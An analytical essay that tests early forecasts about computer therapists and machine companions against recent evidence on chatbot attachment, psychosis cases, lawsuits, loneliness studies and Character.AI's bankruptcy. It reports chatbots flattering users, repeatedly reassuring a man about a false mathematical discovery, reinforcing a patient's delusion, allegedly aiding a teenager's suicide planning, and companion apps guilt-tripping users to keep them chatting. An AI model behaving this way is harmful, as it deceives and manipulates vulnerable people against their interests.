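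Looking back in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) wrote that the students could see the gap between program and person but chose to talk to the program as if it were a person. At the time, the program had seemed to her no more threatening than an interactive diary. She thought their trust in it had less to do with what they expected it to understand than with a lack of trust in people who would.

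By 2007 she was less confident, and suspected that she had underestimated the bond. In a 2001 study, she and her colleagues introduced thirty children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how it tracked movement and imitated people, including the long list of instructions on a screen that made it work. Within minutes the children were again competing for its attention. The study included only children and had no comparison group, but it suggests that explaining how a machine works may not do much to protect people from forming such a bond.

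Some of ELIZA's users probably were fooled. An MIT professor quoted in Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* remembered being amazed at how far people "did not understand they were talking to a computer". Others, like the secretary, did understand. A modern counterpart is the head of safety at OpenAI, who posted in 2023 about an emotional conversation with ChatGPT's new voice mode. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, she felt "heard & warm" and wrote, "Never tried therapy before but this is probably it?" Few people can have had a better understanding of what the program was. Weizenbaum's phrase "delusional thinking" covers both mistaking a machine for a person and feeling heard by a machine, though the feeling isn't a false belief about the machine.

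### How capable he thought machines could become

Weizenbaum's 1976 forecasts of what computers could do were more careful than some of his critics allowed. In a hostile review, John McCarthy took him to be saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) points to a passage where Weizenbaum had written that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle reach. He claimed that a computer's intelligence would always be alien in some human matters because it would learn from a different kind of life.

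Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had worked on AI at Stanford, still found a bolder forecast in the book. In *Weizenbaum book* (1976), he took it to predict that machines would never emulate human creative imagination "to any significant measure". If that is what Weizenbaum meant, he was wrong. In a 2024 experiment, ordinary readers couldn't tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets, and on average preferred ChatGPT's. That may reflect a taste for easy poems, but machines wouldn't have to match human imagination fully to disprove the forecast.

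By 1983 Weizenbaum was less careful. In The New York Review of Books, he reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, a book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck about Japan's plan to build machines that could reason and understand speech. He recalled Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 forecast that machines would handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He wrote that this ambition "remains as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago".

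Simon and Newell had expected this in the "visible future", and Weizenbaum was right to mock their timing. He was also right about Japan's project. He expected it to produce remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and gave it very little chance of full success. It ended in the 1990s without a machine that could converse. But his description of the ambition as "absurd" has not held up, because forty-three years later general-purpose systems do much of an adult's intellectual work.

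Weizenbaum's best forecast about what computers would be able to do was an earlier, more modest one. In 1967 he predicted that technical problems would delay Colby's computer therapy for "a very long time". A therapy chatbot based on a language model first succeeded in a randomised trial 58 years later.

An argument in the same paper counts against Weizenbaum's later position. He wrote that nobody ever understands anyone else completely, because that would require sharing a whole life's experience. People settle for understanding that is good enough for some purpose, and they feel understood when the other person asks relevant questions or solves the problem they posed. By that test, he thought, some of his own programs had understood what their users typed. Current chatbots pass it far more often than ELIZA did. By 1976 he wanted a helper who shared in the other person's experience, which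 is much harder for a machine to do.

### Speech recognition and wiretapping

Weizenbaum gave speech recognition as an example of research that computer scientists ought to avoid. He expected that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford the machines, and he saw no pressing human problem that they would help to solve. According to a University of St Andrews lecture that summarises the passage, he thought the machines would be too expensive even for a large hospital, but might be useful to a navy that wanted to control ships by voice and would be useful for monitoring telephones.

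McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of claiming that the Defense Department paid for the research in order to snoop on calls. Weizenbaum denied this. He had written that the department wanted an automated battlefield, and that large organisations would use speech recognition for snooping if anyone achieved it. He cited a 1975 *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort through almost all cables and telex messages leaving the country. He argued that telephone calls were exempt only because computers couldn't yet understand them.

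That forecast came true. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which The Intercept published in 2015, show that the agency had been turning recorded calls into rough, searchable transcripts for nearly a decade. Some American prisons now use software to transcribe inmates' calls and search them for suspicious words.

Weizenbaum was wrong about who else would use speech recognition, partly because he overestimated its price. Hospitals, which he thought could not afford it, were among its first big customers because doctors dictate so many notes. Phones now caption speech for deaf people at no extra charge. Lederberg made a better forecast in 1976, when he wrote that such machines might make large-scale wiretapping irresistible and might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. Both have largely happened, though many typists lost their jobs as a result.

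### The bargain of convenience for autonomy

The 1983 review also contains a broader forecast, made in response to an "intelligent newspaper" that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had imagined. The newspaper would track its owner's browsing, learn what made that person laugh or fume, and supply more of it. Weizenbaum remarked that such a system could just as easily help the police find out who was angry about what. He asked whether people would be eager for a "Faustian bargain", in which they got the things and entertainments they wanted and gave up "their right and responsibility to determine their own values". He then wrote that the world was well on its way to such a bargain. His evidence was mainly that parents left their children in front of the television, and that many schoolchildren and patients preferred computers to teachers and doctors.

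The passage describes personalised news feeds impressively well, though much of the credit belongs to the two authors Weizenbaum was attacking. The bargain itself is hard to assess as a prediction, because he didn't say how anyone could tell whether a person had given up deciding what to value.

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tried to measure something close to what Weizenbaum had warned about. They used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One sign was a user asking Claude to judge who was right in a relationship and accepting its answer. They rated the potential for distortion as severe in about one conversation in 2,100 for users' values and about one in 1,300 for their beliefs about reality. These are estimates of risk from transcripts, and the researchers couldn't follow the users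 to see what they did next.

On this evidence, few people are handing over their values entirely. But users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for harm, which fits Weizenbaum's fear that people would make the bargain eagerly. His argument, though, was about gradual change in populations over decades, which a rate per conversation can't confirm or rule out.

In December 1983, Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum argued on the letters page about another of the book's inventions, a robot that would listen to old people's stories without ever getting bored. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said they had meant it as an obvious "sendup". Weizenbaum, who was horrified by the idea, replied that such machines could and would be built, and that calling it a joke didn't help. His forecast turned out to be better than theirs.

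### What people now attribute to chatbots

Recent experiments have separated several beliefs that Weizenbaum treated as one. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two thirds chose a number above 1, though that includes anyone who thought it barely possible. In an experiment published in 2025, they and the philosopher Jonathan Birch had 410 people rate a language model's mental abilities and then make decisions, which they could revise after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who credited it with feelings did not, and if anything took it less often.

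A person can trust a chatbot too much without imagining that it has an inner life. This danger differs from the one Weizenbaum saw in his secretary's reaction and is closer to his third shock, that an educated audience believed a small program had solved the problem of language.

Other results support Turkle. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, also published in 2025, researchers gave people AI-written replies to their emotional experiences and told some of them that a person had written the reply. People found the replies less empathic and supportive when they thought a machine had written them, even when the replies were equally good.

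Short conversations can change what people believe. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported in October 2025 that leading chatbots endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbot more highly. Because participants were assigned to chatbots at random, this is good evidence that the flattery caused the change.

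Talking to a program can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it briefly with a version of GPT-4 instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Weizenbaum was therefore right that brief exposure to a program can have a powerful effect on belief, but he didn't consider that it might reduce delusions as well as cause them.

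### Psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional reliance

In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Nobody in Weizenbaum's stories had a delusion by that definition, but many reports since 2025 describe ChatGPT users who did.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on the about 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

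| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers are large enough to matter to any health service, but they are almost no evidence of cause. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization, and more have bipolar disorder, which can produce mania. About one in 1,400 ChatGPT users showed possible signs of either. Even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mental health, millions of its users would still have one of these illnesses.

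The estimates are also fragile, because the signs are so rare. Suppose OpenAI's software wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000. That error alone would produce

1 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05 per cent

of users, or most of the figure for psychosis and mania. An error in the other direction is just as possible, since many people with delusions never mention them to a chatbot. Emotional attachment raises a further problem, because a person who neglects friends for ChatGPT may have been losing those friends already.

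Clinical reports cover fewer people in more detail. In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen a dozen patients hospitalized that year after losing touch with reality while using AI. Joseph Pierre and colleagues, also in San Francisco, published a case with the chat logs. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment, then relapsed a few months later after stopping her antipsychotic medicine, sleeping badly and returning to the chatbot.

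The logs leave little doubt that the chatbot reinforced her belief once she had it. They can't show that she would have stayed well without the chatbot, because sleeplessness, medication and grief were also present.

A Danish team looked for such cases more systematically, in the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot had harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Staff don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so there were probably others. But the team also found patients who used chatbots constructively, for company or to learn about their illness.

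A better test of whether chatbots cause psychosis would be whether first episodes have become more common since 2023, and whether the increase is largest among heavy users. Until a study shows that, the safest conclusion is that chatbots can strengthen and prolong delusions in vulnerable people, and may set off some that would not otherwise have occurred.

The most doubtful part of Weizenbaum's claim is still that it applied to "quite normal people". Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, came closest to fitting that description. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and he ended up believing that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming consequences for computer security. He asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he asked Google's Gemini, which told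 him it was very unlikely.

The *New York Times*, which examined the transcript, reported that Brooks spent about 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days. Weizenbaum's secretary, by comparison, had typed a few sentences. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Weizenbaum did not warn about long exposure to a flattering program, though such a forecast would look remarkable now.

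### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Brooks is one of the people who have sued OpenAI. The best-known case began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company over his suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no one had ended the conversation.

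OpenAI denied responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it said that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the program had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around the safeguards.

Seven more suits followed in California on one day in November 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three, including Brooks's, concerned people who said ChatGPT had led them into delusions or a breakdown. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. Families have brought similar claims against the makers of companion apps.

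The transcripts in these cases are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, some of which is very hard to defend, but weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Raine's parents and OpenAI can both quote the same conversations, since ChatGPT apparently urged him to get help and also failed him. Lawyers choose the cases with the most damning logs, so even a long list of suits can't show how common such harm is. A court needs to decide only whether ChatGPT was, on the balance of probability, a substantial cause of one injury. A jury could reasonably find that it was, even in a case from which no scientist would generalise.

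Weizenbaum expected people to blame the computer so that nobody had to take responsibility. He didn't foresee this kind of dispute, in which the families argue that a company is responsible for what its computer told people.

### Whether therapy should be left to people

Weizenbaum's central argument doesn't depend on any of these harms. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who helped build some of the first expert systems, summarizes it in three steps. Weizenbaum holds that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. He also holds that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience can't be put into words. He concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of people and empathy for them.

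Buchanan replied that treating people as anonymous is sometimes desirable, as in voting. The conclusion also depends on the premise that using something that doesn't understand you amounts to being treated as an object. A self-help book doesn't understand its reader, but hardly anyone thinks reading one is degrading.

Weizenbaum's best argument against machine therapy is in his reply to McCarthy, who saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum wrote that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that the question is what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that patients of a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. The little evidence on this social forecast goes against it. Participants in the four-week Therabot trial rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist. But four weeks is a short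 time to change anyone's idea of what a person is, and Weizenbaum was worried about the effect on a whole culture.

Colby replied that patients in state hospitals had nobody else to talk to. Weizenbaum partly answered this in the 1983 review, where he wrote that if patients preferred computers to doctors, somebody should find out what was wrong with the doctors and fix it before using a machine. This is good advice for a health service, but it does little for a person who needs help this week. The shortage Colby complained about in 1966 still exists, so anyone who wants to forbid the machine has to say what patients should do in the meantime.

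Buchanan had a different remedy for the dangers of relying on computers. He expected competent managers and doctors to understand the basis for a program's decisions and be ready to override it, and he expected programs to become safer as they learned to explain their reasoning. This was plausible in 1976, when an expert system could list the rules it had applied. It is much less reassuring about language models, whose developers can't fully explain their replies. Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to programs that nobody understands, and his warning about them has held up better than his critic's remedy.

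Weizenbaum was weakest on how to decide which research to stop. He wanted scientists to renounce work that would substitute a machine for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and work with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects. Buchanan pointed out that the second rule would exclude almost any research interesting enough to use in the next century. Weizenbaum also suggested that scientists could refuse some work without stating a reason, and Buchanan objected that the public can't make informed decisions if scientists won't give their reasons.

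### Laws on AI therapy

Legislators have mostly cited safety as their reason for restricting AI therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for administration and, with the patient's consent, for help with records. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

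Nevada passed a law two months earlier that stops companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah regulates mental health chatbots rather than banning them. The chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and their makers may not sell what users tell them.

Supporters of a ban argue that licensing lets patients hold a therapist to account, since a therapist who does harm can lose the licence, while a chatbot faces no comparable penalty. They can also cite a 2025 study by Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere, which tested chatbots against standards drawn from guides for therapists. The chatbots sometimes encouraged delusional thinking and missed signs of suicidal intent. The team also argued that a therapeutic relationship may require a helper with an identity and something at stake, a point Weizenbaum would have recognised.

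Opponents answer with Colby's argument about the shortage of therapists. The Illinois law also seems to forbid the supervised arrangement he proposed, which had good results in the Therabot trial.

The exemptions also let a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy keep discussing a user's depression, while an app that clinicians designed for that purpose must leave the state or stop calling itself therapy. Yet most of the delusions and deaths described in the lawsuits involved ChatGPT, in conversations that often began with homework or other ordinary questions. Utah's rules have the same gap because they apply only to chatbots that present themselves as help with mental health. A law aimed at these harms would have to cover how a chatbot behaves weeks into a conversation, however its maker describes it.

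## Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Frude on machine companions

In 1983 two books forecast that people would keep computers for company. In *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck imagined a robot that would look after old people and listen to their stories. In *The Intimate Machine*, the British psychologist Neil Frude argued that people would grow attached to machines built to please them. Frude was right about the attachment but seems to have expected it about 25 years too soon. Machines can now converse and remember as the imagined robot would, but none can yet do its physical work, and the people who talk to machines for company are more often young than old. Both books also predicted that such machines would relieve loneliness. Chatbots relieve it for minutes or days, but studies over weeks or months have found little lasting benefit and some signs of harm.

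### The geriatric robot and the purring machine

Feigenbaum and McCorduck described a robot that bathes its owner, feeds them and wheels them out into the sun. "The very best thing about the geriatric robot is that it *listens*," they wrote, in a passage that Weizenbaum quoted in his hostile review for The New York Review of Books. The robot asks to hear once more about the owner's wonderful or dreadful children, knows which stories are the favourites and never tires of them, whereas human carers "grow bored, get greedy, want variety". The passage doesn't say when such a robot would exist. Feigenbaum and McCorduck later said they had been joking, but their claims can be checked against what has happened since, and other people have tried to build the machine.

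Frude was serious about machine companions. He was a lecturer in clinical psychology at University College, Cardiff, and had set out his argument in "Animistics", an article for Personal Computer World (1980), three years before the book. His first premise was that people want close relationships and are better off with them. In surveys the happiest people were those with several close friends, while single, widowed and divorced people ran a higher risk of depression, alcoholism and suicide. His second premise was that people tend to treat objects as if they were alive, which psychologists call animism. In the 1940s Albert Michotte showed people moving shapes that seemed to collide, and some described one shape as pushing another "viciously". Lonely people already got some of the rewards of friendship from pets such as cats, budgies and tortoises, and Frude reasoned that a machine that could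 talk ought to provide more.

He pictured the machine covered in fur, "contentedly purring away in every old lady's lap", telling her that it loved and needed her and reminding her to take her tablets. It would have no screen or flashing lights. Its voice would include coughs and giggles, because he found the speech synthesisers of the day harsh and schoolmasterly.

His weakest claim was that nobody needed to wait for better technology. He argued that mistakes matter less in small talk than in a practical task, and that people would adjust their speech to suit the machine, as they do with small children. He concluded that the job would call for a playwright's skills more than an advanced programmer's. Washington Monthly's *The Heart of a New Machine* (1983) made a similar argument, suggesting that perhaps 90 per cent of regular communication is mundane, even between husband and wife.

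Frude wrote in 1980 that it "cannot be long" before somebody put the parts together, but he didn't name a year. If he meant ten years, he expected companions by about 1990. Tamagotchi and Furby toys sold in the tens of millions in the late 1990s, but they couldn't hold a conversation. Savin-Baden, Tombs and Bhakta judged in *Beyond robotic wastelands of time* (2015) that his hopes "remain unrealised". In *The Intimate Machine*, an interview with Jandrić that shares the book's title, Frude admitted that he had been too optimistic. He said that a successful companion needs animism, artistry and AI, and that AI had been the weak link.

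The 2015 verdict was already becoming outdated. In 2014 Microsoft had launched XiaoIce in China, a chatbot with the personality of a teenage girl, and by 2018 Microsoft reported that it had 660 million users. Measured against that launch, Frude's prediction was about 25 years too early. He had also imagined a lonely person sitting by the fire with a replica of a dead spouse. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda, an entrepreneur in San Francisco, made a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. People's reactions to it encouraged her to develop Replika, a companion app that opened to the public in 2017.

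### What Japan's Fifth Generation project delivered

The robot was a small part of a book about Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme that began in 1982. The project had about ten years to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and talk with their users. One target was a translation program with a 100,000-word vocabulary that would get 90 per cent of the work right and leave the rest to people.

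John McCarthy visited the project's research centre and reviewed the book for Reason (1983). The plan was to build machines in which many processors worked on logical problems at once, and he had little doubt that this part would succeed. But when he asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He thought common sense would require fundamental discoveries, which nobody could schedule.

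McCarthy was right on both points. The project built working machines with hundreds of processors and the software to run them, but its programs for understanding language never got beyond laboratory prototypes, so it met none of its aims for conversation. The book's main forecast, that "knowledge engineering" (building expert systems) would dominate computing by the 1990s, failed even sooner. In *AI: Great Expectations* (1988), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the boom in expert systems had already collapsed because they were "extremely brittle" outside the narrow range their rules covered.

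### Robots that care and robots that talk

The robot forecast has failed most clearly on physical care. As of December 2026, nobody sells a robot that can bathe an old person, feed them and take them outside. Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of industrial robots, later promoted a similar machine for the home. Nine years after he described it, Robohub's *Eldercare robots* found that most products did only one job and weren't for home use. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo are developing a more ambitious robot, a 150-kilogram humanoid called AIREC that can roll a person onto their side. In 2025 its lead researcher expected it to be ready around 2030 and to cost at least 10 million yen, or about $67,000.

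Frude's point about mistakes helps to explain why conversation came before physical care. A robot that misjudges its grip while helping someone bathe can break their hip, which is far more serious than the brief confusion a chatbot causes by misunderstanding a story about the grandchildren.

The closest thing to his purring machine is PARO, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal. It has white fur and responds to touch, light and sound. It doesn't talk, and Times Higher Education's *My friend the robot* points out that it can't help with chores or with getting about. About a decade after its debut, its makers had sold only 4,000, most of them in Japan, according to The Open University.

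PARO does seem to help some people. In a New Zealand trial with 40 residents of a care home and hospital, those who spent time with it twice a week for 12 weeks became less lonely than those who had the usual activities. A larger Australian trial, published in 2017, tested whether the robotics made any difference. Researchers assigned 415 people with dementia, by care home, to PARO, to a PARO with its robotic features switched off, or to usual care. The working robot held people's attention better than the switched-off one. It also improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but on those measures it had no clear advantage over the switched-off version. That supports Frude's premise about animism, since people needed very little from the object, but it weakens the case for selling them a robot.

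Simple talking dolls have had similar effects. The Oxford Times' *Want an artificial pet* describes a Japanese widow who kissed her doll, Puel, while it talked to her, and who felt safe hearing it chatter in the next room. She preferred this to praying at her husband's shrine as a way to feel less lonely.

ElliQ, a tabletop device from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, was a further step towards the robot that listens. *Meet ElliQ, the robot who wants to keep Grandma company* (Zeitchik, 2022) describes a morning when it asked its owner how she had slept and suggested some exercise, which she put off because she was going to church. New York State has since given ElliQ to more than 800 older people, and the state's office for the ageing announced a 95 per cent reduction in loneliness among them. That figure was based on users' own reports, with no comparison group, and more plausibly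 means that 95 per cent of them said the device had helped.

The forecast that machines would converse has come true, at least for people who can manage the equipment. ElliQ's makers added a language model in 2024, and anyone with a phone can talk aloud to ChatGPT. The forecast that machines would remember their users has largely come true too. ElliQ can help its owner record a memoir, and since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations, though it can still forget or muddle details. In *You're Never Alone with a Fluffy Micro*, a magazine column that extended Frude's idea, Tebbutt (1983) expected the machine to memorise its owner's likes and dislikes from the moment it was switched on. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also wrote that when their robot asks to hear a story again, "it means it", a claim that no observation of its behaviour could settle.

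### The people who use companions

Both forecasts were mainly about old people. Three American surveys from 2025 suggest that younger people have taken up machine companions faster. Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of media, questioned 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The Pew Research Center questioned 1,458 in the same age range, and the AP-NORC Center questioned 1,437 adults.

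| Survey | Group | What they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Ages 13–17 | Tried an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| Common Sense Media | Ages 13–17 | Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Common Sense Media | Ages 13–17 | Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Pew | Ages 13–17 | Used Character.AI | 9% |
| AP-NORC | All adults | Used AI for companionship | 16% |
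| AP-NORC | Adults under 30 | Used AI for companionship | 25% |

The 72 per cent figure attracted the most attention but is the least informative, because it includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity. The survey's definition was also broad enough that some of them may have had a general-purpose chatbot in mind. The share who used one socially, a third, is a better guide to how many teenagers treat a machine as company. Most teenage users of companions still said they spent more time with real friends.

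The forecasters' focus on old people was an understandable mistake, since people often associate loneliness with old age and living alone. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that loneliness was most common among adolescents and young adults. These age groups are also the most used to typing their thoughts into a phone. Frude expected manufacturers to overcome people's self-consciousness by giving machines fur and a warm body, but young users did not need these features.

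### Relief after a chat and loneliness after a month

The best evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching videos didn't help. In another, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after the sessions. The researchers found that feeling heard explained much of the effect. This supports Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who had jokingly singled out listening as their robot's best feature.

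Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a longer randomised trial in March 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Those who spent the most time with the chatbot tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

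Loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but participants chose how long to spend on it. The trial also had no group without the chatbot, so the average improvement might have happened anyway.

A team led by Hannah Rose Kirk, of the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, varied the chatbot instead. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, they made a language model act more or less eager for a relationship with its user. Users became most attached to a moderately eager version. But a month of regular conversations produced no detectable benefit to people's emotional or social health.

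Other studies, most of them published in 2026, also give little reason for optimism. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia assigned about 300 first-year students to text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry. After two weeks, the students who texted each other were less lonely, but the chatbot had reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, from the same university, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who felt isolated became more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, and those who did felt more isolated later.

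Yunhao Yuan and colleagues studied what Reddit users posted before and after they began discussing companion apps, and compared it with posts by similar people who didn't use the apps. Afterwards, the companion users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Neither this study nor the year-long survey assigned anyone to a chatbot, so other causes could explain the results of both. For example, a break-up could lead someone to download an app and also make them lonelier.

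The short-term relief and the disappointing longer-term results can both be real. Suppose someone rates their loneliness at 60 out of 100 before a chat and 53 after it, every evening for four weeks. Suppose also that the chats replace phone calls to friends, and that the starting level rises by a quarter of a point a day as those friendships weaken:

28 × 0.25 = 7

By the end of the month, each chat still brings seven points of relief, but only from 67 to 60, the person's level before the first chat. This would look like a success in an experiment that measures people before and after each chat, but like harm in one that compares the first week with the last.

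A similar pattern could appear even if the apps did no harm, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024, 90 per cent were lonely by a standard measure, far more than among students in general. Any comparison of users with non-users will make such an app look bad unless it allows for that difference.

If the main problem with companions is lost time with friends, they should do the most good for people who have few friends. A housebound widow who talks to ElliQ in the morning may not be giving up any other conversation. The results from the New Zealand care home fit this idea, but one small trial of a robot seal isn't enough to establish it. Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Frude may therefore have picked the people a companion would help most, even though they were wrong about who would use one.

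### Character.AI's rise and bankruptcy

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened its service to the public in 2022. Its users talk to characters that other users have made, including fictional heroes, therapists and boyfriends. In March 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology and rehired both founders.

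In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and other families followed. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the mother's case go ahead and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US constitution. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

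In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the suits, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death. The transcripts alone don't show whether it did, and the same is true in the suits against OpenAI.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) lists lawsuits, safety investigations and copyright disputes among its problems. The company had also lost its founders and had to compete with free general-purpose chatbots. Its failure therefore isn't good evidence that companionship is a bad business.

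The bankruptcy put users' private conversations up for sale. Officials from 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for how users' data should be handled. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract. The leading bidder, a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, wanted to keep its backer secret. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, a judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

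On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Together the two bids come to about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of minors. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million. Spread over the remaining American accounts, that is

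24.7 million ÷ (21 million − 2.1 million) ≈ 1.3

dollars each, with the brand and the software included. A court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go ahead, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

### Who profits from the attachment

Feigenbaum and McCorduck assumed that a machine would have no selfish motives. Their robot isn't waiting to inherit its owner's money, as a relative might be. "It's there because it's yours," they wrote, without considering that someone other than the owner might control it.

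Most companions are services, and their users own very little. In February 2023 Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role play, and many users said they felt they had lost a partner. In late 2024 the company behind Moxie, an $800 robot for children, ran out of money and warned parents that the robot would stop working when its servers closed. Character.AI's users have now learned that a company can sell what they told its characters. The stories an old person told a robot would be no safer if the robot depended on a company in the same way.

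Frude came closer. He wrote that economic pressure made companions seem inevitable and that there was "a lot of money to be made". He described a fur-covered machine that tells an old lady it loves and needs her, and called it the dream of every chip salesman. So he foresaw that companies would create attachment for profit. But a salesman makes his money when she buys the machine, and has no reason to mind if she then stops using it and sees friends instead. A company that charges a subscription or shows advertisements has a continuing interest in how much time she spends with it.

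That interest has influenced how companies design companions. XiaoIce's developers at Microsoft wrote in 2018 that they had designed it for long-term engagement, which they measured by the average number of exchanges in a conversation, which was 23. In 2025 De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. About two in five responses used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. The people who stayed were mostly curious or annoyed and weren't enjoying themselves more.

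A company can also have reasons to avoid harming its users. People were more likely to say they would leave an app when its chatbot responded manipulatively to their goodbyes, and the lawsuits against Character.AI were expensive. But users may not notice that they are losing friends over several months, and a company has little commercial reason to point it out.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Frude imagined a law that would protect the dead by forbidding replicas of a person until 50 years after their death. The first laws on companion chatbots mainly protect children and people at risk of suicide. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

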